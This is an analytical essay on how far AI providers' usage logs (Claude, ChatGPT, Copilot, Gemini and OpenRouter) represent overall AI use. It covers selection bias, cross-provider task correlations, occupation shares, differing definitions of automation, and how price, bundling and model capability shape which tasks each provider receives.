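In a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, responses from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as informative as a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because collecting more biased data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

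The size of ρ means little without f, even when ρ is as small as 0.005. If provider A published a random sample of one in every thousand of its records, ρ would fall from 0.55 to about 0.016, because almost every use would be outside the published data, but the error would still be 47 points. Companies usually publish statistics from a small sample of their traffic, so even severe selection would produce a tiny correlation.

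Even a very large provider's log can misstate what people use AI for. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on Meng's work, notes that a sample of 99 percent of the population will have almost no error even if the sampling is somewhat biased. A sample that is merely big can still have a large error. If ρ stayed at −0.28, provider B would have to handle about 97 percent of all AI use before its error on coding fell to 2 points.

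The size and variety of a log don't establish how closely it matches AI use as a whole. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* cites a sample of 1.5 million conversations and 700 million weekly users when it calls the underlying study the most comprehensive yet of actual consumer use. Iscenko and colleagues write that ATLAS pools a larger quantity and variety of interactions than earlier work had explored together. Size helps researchers study rare tasks, and variety may reduce selection bias if the added products attract different uses. Chatterji and colleagues describe their data more narrowly, as a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, which is a fair description for that population.

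Nobody can tell from a log alone how far it is from representing all AI use. The log contains only the uses that were recorded, so it has no direct information about how they differ from the rest. Pollsters can calculate ρ once they have an election result and use it to make a better guess about the next poll, as Meng suggests doing with the 2016 figures. AI use has no equivalent result, so estimating a provider's ρ requires some outside measure of what people do with the products it doesn't log.

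## How different are the pictures from Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini?

Comparing providers' logs can reveal selection bias. If two logs give different shares for the same task, at most one can match AI use as a whole. Matching shares don't rule out bias, because both logs could be wrong in the same direction.

Bick and colleagues compared Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot across the 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs). They calculated each activity's share of use in each company's data, then correlated the shares for each pair of companies. They repeated this after merging the activities into 37 categories and then into nine. Google hasn't published its task-level data, so they had to leave Gemini out.

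| Pair | Shares, 332 activities | Ranks, 332 activities | Shares, 37 categories | Shares, 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of shares lie on a straight line, and a correlation of 0 that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the fraction of the variation in one log's shares that the other's account for. For single activities, that fraction is 14 percent for ChatGPT and Claude, 7 percent for ChatGPT and Copilot, and less than 1 percent for Claude and Copilot, so knowing Copilot's shares barely helps to predict Claude's.

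### Each log has a different leading task

The low correlations come largely from a few very common activities.

| Share of use (%) | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Edit written materials or documents | 3.7 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 0.7 | 3.5 | 23.2 |
| Ten largest activities in that log, combined | 46.0 | 53.0 | 60.8 |

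System design is the largest activity in Claude's log but close to negligible in ChatGPT's and Copilot's. The largest activity is editing in ChatGPT's log and gathering information in Copilot's. No activity in Claude's log besides system design reaches 7 percent. In ChatGPT's log, the only other activity that reaches 7 percent is preparing informational or instructional materials. In Copilot's, the only others are obtaining information about goods or services and responding to customers' problems or inquiries.

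Differences between the products explain some of the gap. The Copilot data come from Bing, and people go to a search engine to look things up. Claude had a reputation among programmers. The classifiers also explain some of the gap, because they tend to put chats under generic labels such as "edit written materials", and the three companies' classifiers work differently. The 0.5 percent in the table therefore doesn't mean that hardly anybody programs with ChatGPT.

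Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the top ten tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24 percent three months earlier. This figure can't be compared directly with the table's 46 percent for the ten largest activities, because Anthropic counted individual O*NET tasks and Bick and colleagues counted IWAs. IWAs are much broader, so the top ten would cover a larger share even of the same conversations.

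### Why the ranks agree better than the shares

The rank correlations, from 0.62 to 0.69, are much higher than the ordinary ones. Bick and colleagues calculated them by replacing each share with its rank, so the largest activity counts as first whether it makes up 5 percent of use or 25 percent.

Suppose two logs each contain six tasks. In the first log, the tasks have shares of 50, 20, 12, 9, 6 and 3 percent. The second log is the same except that the top two tasks are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.94, since four tasks keep their positions and the other two move by one. The ordinary correlation is only 0.40, because it gives the most weight to shares far from the average, and the swap moves the 50 percent share to a different task.

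The real logs are even more lopsided. With 332 activities, the average share is 0.3 percent, so the leading activity in each log is between 50 and 77 times the average. The ordinary correlation depends mostly on whether the same few activities are the largest in each log, and they aren't. The rank correlation gives as much weight to an activity that moves from 200th place to 210th as to one that moves from 1st to 11th. The logs broadly agree on which activities are common and which are rare, but not on the shares of the most common ones.

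Which correlation matters depends on how the shares are used. The rank correlations are somewhat reassuring for a researcher who only wants to separate the activities people use AI for from those they don't. But a researcher who estimates productivity gains by multiplying each activity's share by the time AI saves on it needs the shares themselves to be right. The logs are not interchangeable for that purpose, because when one activity's share is 10 percentage points higher than another's in Copilot's log, it is on average only 0.6 points higher in Claude's.

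### What merging the categories does

One company may file a chat under "edit documents" while another files a similar chat under a neighbouring activity. If the logs differed only for this reason, merging neighbouring activities should remove the difference. It nearly does for ChatGPT and Claude, whose correlation rises from 0.38 before merging to 0.72 with 37 categories and 0.94 with nine.

Merging the 332 activities into nine categories leaves Copilot's correlation with ChatGPT at 0.26 and lowers its correlation with Claude from 0.08 to 0.04. Confusion between similar activities therefore doesn't explain why Copilot's log is different. To check whether the difference came from using Microsoft's labels for the user's goal, Bick and colleagues also tried the labels for what the AI did, and got similar results.

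The 0.94 correlation comes from only nine categories, so one or two large ones can determine it. A high correlation also shows only that the shares rise and fall together, not that they are equal. And nine categories are too coarse for most of the questions economists want to answer with these data, such as which occupations AI is likely to change.

### The data come from different years

The Copilot conversations date from January to September 2024. For Claude, Bick and colleagues used a dataset that Anthropic released in March 2025, and for ChatGPT they used the first Signals release, which runs to December 2025. AI products changed a great deal over this period, which explains some of the apparent differences between companies.

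The mix of uses in a provider's logs can change within months. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, the share of Claude.ai conversations about computing tasks fell by 18 percent between August 2025 and February 2026, while the share in its API traffic rose by 14 percent, as programmers moved from the chat app to Claude Code. A new sample of chats would therefore probably contain less system design than the one in the comparison. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that creating, analysing and finding media has grown to 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide since the company launched a new image model in April 2026.

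Time is unlikely to explain all the differences between the companies, though. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of Claude conversations in December 2024 and again in February 2026, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. That is higher than any of the rank correlations between companies, although the comparison is rough because those cover activities rather than occupations. Even with that correlation, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking over the fourteen months.

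Geography differs too. The ChatGPT and Copilot figures cover only the United States, while Anthropic drew its sample from users around the world.

Researchers can now compare ChatGPT and Claude over the same months, because OpenAI's individual data and Anthropic's latest report both include April and May 2026. But Bick and colleagues note that Microsoft has released no newer Copilot data since its original study, so any comparison that includes Copilot still compares 2024 data with data from a later year.

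### Occupations

Employment is the natural benchmark for comparing occupations. The table compares Claude's chat data for February 2026, compiled by Yin and Ogut, with US employment. It also shows the direction of the difference from employment that Iscenko and colleagues found for Gemini in April 2026.

| Occupation group | US employment (%) | Claude chats (%) | Claude's representation ratio | Gemini |
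|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 32.3 | 9.5 | Over-represented |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports, media | 1.4 | 10.4 | 7.4 | Over-represented |
| Business and financial | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.7 | Over-represented |
| Sales | 8.7 | 4.9 | 0.6 | Under-represented |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | Under-represented |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | Under-represented |

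Claude and Gemini match in five of the six groups. The exception is business and finance, which is among the most over-represented groups in Gemini's data and slightly under-represented in Claude's. One possible reason is that seasonal questions about tax inflated the shares of some occupations, which Iscenko and colleagues warn may have happened. Another is that Google compared American usage with American employment, whereas Claude's sample is worldwide. Gemini's usage clearly varies by location, with arts and media occupations accounting for 9.4 percent of work-related use in the rich countries of the OECD and 15.9 percent elsewhere.

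Representation varies widely between the 22 major groups. Yin and Ogut put the highest ratio at 72 times the lowest. The shares in their table for February 2026 imply a much wider gap, since computing's ratio is more than 300 times transportation's even after allowing for rounding. Ratios this extreme are sensitive to small changes in the data, because the lowest ones depend on a few conversations in every thousand, but the gap would be large under any reasonable treatment of the figures.

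"Most over-represented" can also be measured in two ways. Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of usage by its share of employment, while Google's list of the most over-represented detailed occupations, which includes financial analysts and software developers, is based on the difference between the shares. The choice can reverse a ranking, so that science occupations rank above education occupations by ratio but below them by difference. Science occupations have 6.3 percent of Claude's chats and 0.9 percent of employment, a ratio of 7 and a difference of 5.4 points. Education occupations have 13.5 percent of chats and 5.8 percent of employment, a ratio of 2.3 and a difference of 7.7 points.

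The figures for ChatGPT and Copilot can't be compared directly with Claude's. Yin and Ogut list them side by side but warn against comparing them. The ChatGPT column comes from a study that divided users into five occupational groups, so lawyers, teachers and nurses all get the same number. The Copilot column is the applicability score from Tomlinson and colleagues, which is not a share of use, so the similar scores for sales (0.292) and computing (0.295) don't mean that people use Copilot as much for sales work as for programming. Yin and Ogut also report rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.79 between Claude's occupational figures and those from Copilot, ChatGPT and a worker survey, but these too compare different kinds of measure.

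Processing choices can change a figure even when the data are the same. Anthropic reports that computing made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while Yin and Ogut calculate 32.3 percent from the data released for that month. A gap of two or three points between two companies may therefore reflect only differences in processing.

None of these mixes is a count of workers, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* provides a way to check how much this matters. It compares the roles that ChatGPT Business users state when they sign up with the tasks in their messages. Almost 17 percent of more than 800,000 work-related messages concerned tasks from another occupation, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. The figure was over 40 percent among messages about occupation-specific tasks, which exclude things like writing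 and scheduling that nearly everybody does.

So when a third of the usage in a log is classified as computing, much of it may come from people in marketing or finance who want a script or a spreadsheet formula. This finding covers business customers who stated a role, and other users may use AI for tasks outside their own occupation more or less often.

### Work and personal use

Iscenko and colleagues classify over 86 percent of conversational Gemini use as unrelated to work. Anthropic reported that 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were personal and 12 percent were coursework, which leaves about 46 percent for work. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study found that more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work by the middle of that year.

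Differences this large are probably partly real. Google's figure includes AI Mode, which is part of its search engine, and most searches aren't for work. But the three percentages don't measure quite the same thing. If work conversations run longer than personal ones, for example, OpenAI's count of messages will make work look more common than Anthropic's count of conversations would.

The companies also categorize use differently. Anthropic separates work, coursework and personal use. OpenAI has only work and non-work, so a student's essay should count as non-work. ChatGPT's 70 percent non-work share should therefore include coursework, which Claude's 42 percent personal share leaves out. Adding coursework brings Claude's non-work share to 54 percent, still well below the other two.

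The split into three also shows a change that a single figure would hide. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35 to 42 percent, while coursework fell by the same 7 points and work stayed at about 46 percent.

A provider with a small work share can still have many people using it for work. Iscenko and colleagues apply Gemini's 14 percent work share to the number of people who use Google's products and estimate between 135 million and 260 million monthly users for work. The estimate is loose because the 14 percent is a share of interactions, and a person who uses Gemini mostly for recipes may also use it for work once a month. Still, it shows why a provider with a low work share could matter more to the economy than one with a high work share, since percentages from separate logs don't measure the relative size of the logs.

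### How many tasks each company has seen

Another popular statistic is the percentage of occupations in which AI use appears in at least a quarter of the tasks. Handa and colleagues put it at 36 percent for Claude in Anthropic's first study, and Anthropic now gives 49 percent. For Gemini it is about 30 percent. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Claude has spread further through people's jobs than Gemini has, even though Gemini has an enormous number of users.

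The thresholds alone rule out that conclusion. Google counts a task only if at least 25 users around the world brought it to Gemini during the two-week sample. Anthropic's first study required 15 conversations from five accounts. A task that 20 people asked about once each would count for Claude but not for Gemini. Iscenko and colleagues say the figures aren't entirely comparable, because the sampling differs and their privacy rules are stricter.

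The 49 percent is also cumulative. Anthropic counts a task if it has appeared in any of its reports, so the number can rise from one report to the next but never fall. If a rare task has a 20 percent chance of passing the threshold in any one sample, the chance that it has passed at least once after five independent samples is 67 percent, even though people are using AI for it no more than before. Google's 30 percent comes from a single sample, so it is fairer to compare it with the 36 percent from Anthropic's first study, though that study is more than a year older.

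Anthropic writes that 49 percent of "jobs" have reached the threshold, but "jobs" here means occupations, each counted once however many people work in it. Google also published a version weighted by employment, in which between 44 and 50 percent of American workers are in occupations where Gemini use covers at least a quarter of tasks. Anthropic's 49 percent happens to fall within that range, but it is a share of occupations, not of workers.

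Gemini's reach looks smaller at higher thresholds. Only 11 percent of occupations have use in at least half of their tasks, and 3 percent in at least three quarters. In 29 percent of occupations, no task reached 25 users.

### Automation

The companies' figures on automation differ even more, and here the definitions do most of the work.

Anthropic sorts conversations by how the user and Claude interact. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, or only passes back error messages and results. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, asks it to check something or wants to learn. By this method, 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations were automation and 52 percent were augmentation in November 2025. Anthropic found that automated use dominated API traffic, although the automated share dropped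 sharply by the following February.

Google uses a stricter test, counting a use as automation only when somebody asks the AI to carry out the core of a work task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. It puts requests for drafts that the user will have to edit or fill in into a separate category. By that definition, automation makes up less than 10 percent of Gemini use in non-routine cognitive work, such as analysis and design, and more than a quarter in routine cognitive work.

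OpenAI doesn't measure automation. It divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, where "doing" means the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. OpenAI reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside it.

A sales manager might send one message asking for a first draft of a quarterly report, with gaps for her to add the numbers. Anthropic's method would probably label this "automation", because she gave an instruction and took the result. Google's would label it "partial drafting", and OpenAI's would label it "doing". The same message could raise the automation rate at one company and lower it at another.

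Google also labels whole clusters rather than single conversations. Iscenko and colleagues call the classifier preliminary and point out that a cluster may contain users with different intentions. If a third of the people in a cluster wanted the AI to do the whole job, the cluster would still get the label that suits the other two thirds, so automation could well be more common than they report.

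The trends are as hard to compare as the levels. Anthropic's recent reports describe a slight shift in the chat app towards augmentation, while OpenAI describes a move "from asking to doing". Both could be true, although they sound like opposites, because a user can ask for a finished product and then spend an hour improving it with the AI. The figure OpenAI gives in support also compares work with leisure rather than this year with last.

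### What the logs agree on

Some results still recur in Claude's and Gemini's data. In both, computing work makes up a much larger share of AI use than of employment, while physical work and food service make up a much smaller share. Anthropic's June 2026 report found the same pattern, with computing at roughly 30 percent of Claude use and transportation, food preparation and construction under-represented.

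The agreement is somewhat informative because the two sets of users are so different. Nearly half of Claude.ai conversations are for work, against about a seventh of conversational Gemini use, so it would be surprising if the two companies had attracted the same unusual people. Still, neither log includes people who don't use AI, and both companies use O*NET's descriptions to decide what counts as computing. The evidence from the other two providers is weaker because OpenAI's individual data leave out its coding agent, Codex, and neither OpenAI's IWA shares nor Microsoft's directly count use by occupation.

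Manual tasks make up 28 percent of the tasks in O*NET but only about 5 percent of work-related Gemini use. Even so, Google's sample contained over ten thousand conversations about the work of car mechanics, such as testing components and rewiring. In conversations about manual tasks, people mostly asked for information.

Google and Anthropic both find that AI use leans towards better-paid occupations. In Google's data, an occupation with 1 percent higher median earnings has more than 2.5 percent higher usage intensity, and the relationship remains after controlling for education. Weighted by Gemini conversations, the median salary is around $83,000, about $20,000 above the national figure. Anthropic estimates the average value of a task on Claude.ai at $47.90 an hour, or almost $100,000 over a full-time year. That is also above the US average, though down from $49.30 an hour three months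 earlier. These figures don't show that Claude's users earn more than Gemini's, because Anthropic's is a mean and Google's is a median, and a few very high salaries raise a mean much more than a median. Both figures also describe the pay of the occupation a task belongs to, not the user's own pay.

Higher pay doesn't mean harder tasks either. Iscenko and colleagues scored the expertise each task requires by how specialised the words in its O*NET description are. Within cognitive work, Gemini use was most over-represented in the quarter of tasks with the lowest scores, which includes translating news reports and writing specifications for goods a company wants to buy.

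## Do differences in what models can do shape the tasks they receive?

Someone with several AI tools can send each task to the one that gives the best result for its price and the effort of using it. A model that is better than its rivals at code will therefore receive many coding tasks, even if people want no more help with code than before. This selection by comparative advantage could explain why system design is so much more common in Claude's log than in ChatGPT's. But price, product design and employers' contracts also affect which provider people use for a task, and a log records only which provider received it.

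### Small leads can attract whole categories of work

Suppose a programmer pays for two assistants and rates their work out of ten. Assistant A gets 8 for code and 7 for emails, and assistant B gets 7 for code and 8 for emails. If they cost the same and are equally easy to use, she sends all her code to A and all her emails to B. Her requests in A's log are then all for code, although B would have done that work nearly as well. The skew in a log is therefore a poor guide to how much the models differ in ability.

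A model can also be better at everything and still receive a narrow mix of tasks. If A got 9 for code and 8 for emails, against 6 and 7.5 for B, the programmer would prefer A for both. But many subscriptions limit usage. If she keeps running out of messages on A, it makes sense to save A for code, where its lead is 3 points, and use B for emails, where the difference is only half a point. Code is A's comparative advantage because its lead is largest there.

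The leading models are close to one another on average. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares their scores on fourteen standard tests. The best all-round model in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6 percent of the top score on each test, so picking the best model for each test would have gained 2.4 points on average. In blind votes by developers on web design, Claude Opus 5 was rated 1,712 and the next model 1,682. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Claude Opus 5 would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons.

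Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest, such as Sol's 12-point lead over other companies' models on one test of long tasks. But even a model that wins only 54 percent of blind comparisons could receive nearly all the web design work of people who always use the top-rated model.

### Three effects of a better model

Suppose provider A from the earlier invented example releases a better coding model. Before the release, A handled 180 of the economy's 1,000 AI uses, including 120 of the 200 coding uses. The new model could bring A 40 coding tasks that rival providers used to handle, or 40 that people used to do without AI. Or it could attract programmers who move all their AI use to A, bringing 20 writing tasks and 20 lookups as well as 40 coding tasks.

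| Effect of the new model | A's coding uses | All of A's uses | Coding share in A's log | Coding share of all AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the release) | 120 | 180 | 67% | 20% |
| Takes tasks from rivals | 160 | 220 | 73% | 20% |
| Creates new AI use | 160 | 220 | 73% | 23% |
| Attracts different users | 160 | 260 | 62% | 20% |

The 40 extra coding tasks change what the economy uses AI for only if they are new, rather than moved from a rival, but A's log looks the same in both cases. When programmers switch to A for its better coding model and bring all their chats, including those unrelated to coding, coding's share of the log falls.

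### Who splits their tasks between providers

Comparative advantage can determine which provider a person uses for each task only if that person uses more than one. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American AI users which platform they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the sample through the online panel Prolific and weighted it to match the age and education of AI users. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent named different main platforms for different tasks.

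Claude was the main assistant for 7 percent of users but the main choice for 33 percent of those who used AI for coding. The corresponding figures were 58 and 39 percent for ChatGPT, and 25 and 15 percent for Gemini. If everyone used AI equally often, Claude's log would overstate coding's share of AI use almost fivefold, while ChatGPT's would understate it by a third and Gemini's by two fifths.

Some of this could come from the kind of people each product attracts. Claude's main users average 33 years old and Gemini's average 42, but Zou finds that the share of users who code with AI falls by only about 4 percentage points per decade of age. The age gap therefore explains little, though occupation could explain much more.

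People who use several assistants don't always divide tasks between them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that 170 active users used an average of 2.8 platforms each and that fewer than a fifth used just one. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more models were less satisfied with Claude and may still have been looking for something better. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people who used several models, but its four-day diaries were too short to show how those users responded to a major release.

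The legal AI firm Harvey is a clear example of a company sorting tasks by what models do best. Harvey built its original system entirely on OpenAI's models. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), it then tested other models on legal work and found Gemini strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 strongest at pre-trial analysis. It now divides tasks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also cites a survey of 100 very large companies, in which the share using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent between May 2025 and January 2026.

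Counting the models a firm uses can exaggerate how much it divides its work among them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied firms that buy AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By mid-2025 about half used more than one model in a month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms gave over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. The economists conclude that most firms with several models are experimenting rather than matching models to tasks.

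That conclusion is less certain for choices between providers. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would appear to use only one model, while a firm that used two OpenAI models on Azure would count as using more than one.

### What a routing service shows

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through a single API, so its records show which models the same group of customers use for different tasks. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) from these records in *State of AI*. To identify tasks, OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 percent of prompts. These prompts came from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The task data cover May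 to November 2025.

| Model developer | Main uses on OpenRouter, by share of that developer's tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% together |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80% until late November |
| Qwen | Programming, 40 to 60% |
| OpenAI | Programming 29% and technology 29% by late 2025 |
| Google | Programming about 18% by late 2025, with translation, science, law and general knowledge |
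| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two thirds |

These differences are as striking as those between the companies' own logs. The design of each company's chat app can't explain them, because OpenRouter's customers use all the models through the same interface. For most of the period, Anthropic also received over 60 percent of what these customers spent on programming. This supports the idea that people choose models for particular tasks.

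Still, customers often reach OpenRouter through another company's app. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) lists the ten apps with the most visible usage in one week of April 2025, and two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, accounted for 79 percent of their tokens. If an app's developers tune it to work well with Claude, its users will send code to Claude partly because of the app.

Counting tokens instead of requests also inflates programming's share of use. Programming had grown to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, but its prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming made up half of all tokens and its requests were 3.5 times as long as the others, it would make up only about 22 percent of requests.

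OpenRouter's customers are also a selected group. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately young and at startups. OpenRouter's data exclude people who chat in ChatGPT or code in Cursor, and companies that buy directly from a model's developer. The data therefore can't supply the missing count of all AI use and show only how one unusual group divides its tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledge in their limitations section that their view of large-scale use is partial, so their description of it as "representative" is too generous.

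Even within this group, the most capable model doesn't receive every task. Demirer and colleagues scored each model on eight benchmarks and averaged the scores of the models people used in each category. Programming had the highest average, at 0.51, and translation the lowest, at 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Translators seem to have found cheap models good enough, paying $0.17 per million input tokens. A later version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found that no single model dominates across uses.

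A model can be excellent at translation but receive few translation tasks because people use a cheaper model for them. An economist who read the log as a list of what the model is good at would miss translation.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Researchers can use new releases to separate new AI use from tasks that a model takes from its rivals. If a model takes tasks from its rivals, their usage should fall when it is released. Demirer and colleagues plotted daily tokens on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several releases in 2025, comparing each new model with the five most popular models at the time.

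When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced much of 3.7 Sonnet's usage in the same way. Such upgrades may do little to change a provider's mix of tasks, because the same customers seem to continue the same work.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not especially capable. Its use grew quickly without any visible fall in the use of other models. The same was true of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which accounted for a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that both models expanded the market.

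Growth on OpenRouter isn't necessarily new AI use, though. Roo Code offered Grok Code Fast 1 free, so some of the extra tokens may have come from people who had been coding with a product outside OpenRouter. Fradkin explicitly assumes that a release doesn't cause people to move to OpenRouter or away from it, but a free model in a popular coding app might do so.

Fast overall growth can also hide a model's losses. By Fradkin's figures, OpenRouter's daily tokens rose from about 50 billion in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April. At that pace, a model that kept its share would grow by more than 40 percent in 20 days. A model whose usage stayed flat would end up about 30 percent below that level, but a chart of its usage would show no drop. Usage of DeepSeek's chat model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share, so their flat usage may hide losses of this kind.

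People don't always switch to the model with the best benchmark scores. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude also scored lower on a coding benchmark, at 60 percent to Gemini's 73 percent. Yet it remained the most popular model in the coding tools Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with those tools, or strengths the benchmark didn't measure.

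Habit may matter too. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. They argue that customers who need a job done stay with the first model that does it well. If they are right, the tasks in a provider's log partly reflect which jobs its past models were the first to do well.

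### Choosing between models from the same company

People can choose between models within a single product, while the brand and most of the design stay the same. Anthropic's Opus models are more capable and more expensive than its Sonnet and Haiku models. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55 percent of computing tasks and 45 percent of educational tasks, compared with 51 percent overall.

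Users also chose Opus more often for better-paid work. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of a task's occupation, Opus's share of conversations rose by 1.5 percentage points in the chat app and 2.8 points in the API. API customers pay by the token and can set a model for each job, so they have more reason to match the model to the task.

The differences in use between Opus and the other models are fairly small. If computing made up 35 percent of paying users' conversations, as it did on Claude.ai as a whole, it would make up 38 percent of a log containing only Opus conversations and 32 percent of a log of the other models' conversations. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT in system design is far larger.

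Comparing Opus with Sonnet probably understates how much capability shapes the tasks a model receives. Opus is better than Sonnet at complex work in general, whereas models from different companies may have different specialities. Sonnet was also the default, and some people never change a default. The Opus figures may also reflect concern about usage limits as well as the model's ability. Anthropic points out that students may be more careful about those limits, and that Sonnet may already be good enough for most coursework.

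### The same models in different products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the most capable models much more often than the company's other products do. In the June 2026 report, Opus served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork. (The 10 percent is far below February's 51 percent, probably in part because the earlier figure covered only paying users.) The better model may not be the reason people use Claude Code differently.

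Anthropic tested this by rating how much each session left to the AI's judgment, from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. Among sessions that ran on Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points, about 70 percent as large. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

That seems right, but programmers who like to delegate may choose Claude Code in the first place. The comparison holds the class of model constant but doesn't control for differences in the people or their tasks. About a third of the overall gap in delegation comes from people asking for different kinds of output in each product. The rest comes from people delegating more when they ask for the same kind of output.

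The task mix also differs between channels offering the same family of models. Yin and Ogut report that computing occupations make up 32 percent of Claude's consumer conversations and 52 percent of its enterprise conversations, which come through the API. Anthropic's own figures for November 2025 are closer together, at 34 and 46 percent. Either gap is large for a comparison within one company, and large enough that regressions on the two channels give employment effects with opposite signs.

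Yin and Ogut treat the different user bases as the remaining explanation for the gap, since the company, models and classifier are the same. The way usage is counted may also explain part of the gap. A Claude Code session enters the API data as many small requests, so some of the extra computing there may be the same amount of work counted more times.

### Price, bundling, contracts and refusals

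Price can change who uses a model and what they use it for, even when its abilities stay the same. Programming often made up over 80 percent of xAI's tokens on OpenRouter until late November 2025, when roleplay, academic work and general technology questions grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to consumer apps that had begun offering xAI's model for free. Most likely, people who weren't developers had started using the model, rather than the model having suddenly improved at roleplay.

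Several companies often host the same open-weight model, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues found that a host charging 1 percent less for the same model received about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheap host automatically. When Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But better models usually cost more, so that comparison understates the effect of price.

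When a model is bundled with other products, people can end up using it for tasks without comparing it with other models. In Zou's survey, 28 percent of Copilot's paying users had bought it themselves, compared with 79 percent of ChatGPT's. The other Copilot users had it through an employer or school. Copilot's share of work tasks was also about twice its share of personal ones. Somebody whose employer adds Copilot to Word may use it for reports because it is already there. Similarly, Google's AI Mode receives factual questions because people are already using the search engine.

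Yin and Ogut list contracts, prices and product launches among the influences on a provider's mix of tasks. An employer's contract can affect thousands of workers at once. Between its first and fifth data releases, Anthropic replaced its models several times, but it also launched Claude Code, changed its prices at least twice and gained many enterprise customers. A change in Claude's task shares over that period therefore can't be attributed to better models alone.

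Refusals also keep tasks out of a provider's log, just as a lack of ability does, because users take those tasks to other models. Roleplay made up about half of the tokens that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser content filters are one reason. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because closed models still handled 42 percent of all roleplay tokens in late 2025, and open models were also much cheaper. But a provider could start receiving the tasks it refuses by changing its policy, without improving its model.

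### Less coding, or coding somewhere else?

The top ten tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 24 percent in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026. Many of those tasks involve code, and the largest in November, fixing software errors, accounted for 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to coding that moved from the chat app to Claude Code, which it counts in its API data, so the fall doesn't by itself show that people were using Claude less for coding.

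Suppose a chat app has 1,000 conversations, 340 of them about code, and an API has 500 records, 230 of them about code. Programmers then move 100 of the coding conversations to an agent that splits each one into ten API records.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Coding share in the chat app | 34% | 27% |
| Coding share in the API | 46% | 82% |
| Coding share of both logs added together | 38% | 61% |

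Everyone in the example does the same amount of coding as before, but the chat log alone shows a decline and the two logs together show a large increase. If the company counted each of the 100 moved sessions once, the combined share would stay at 38 percent.

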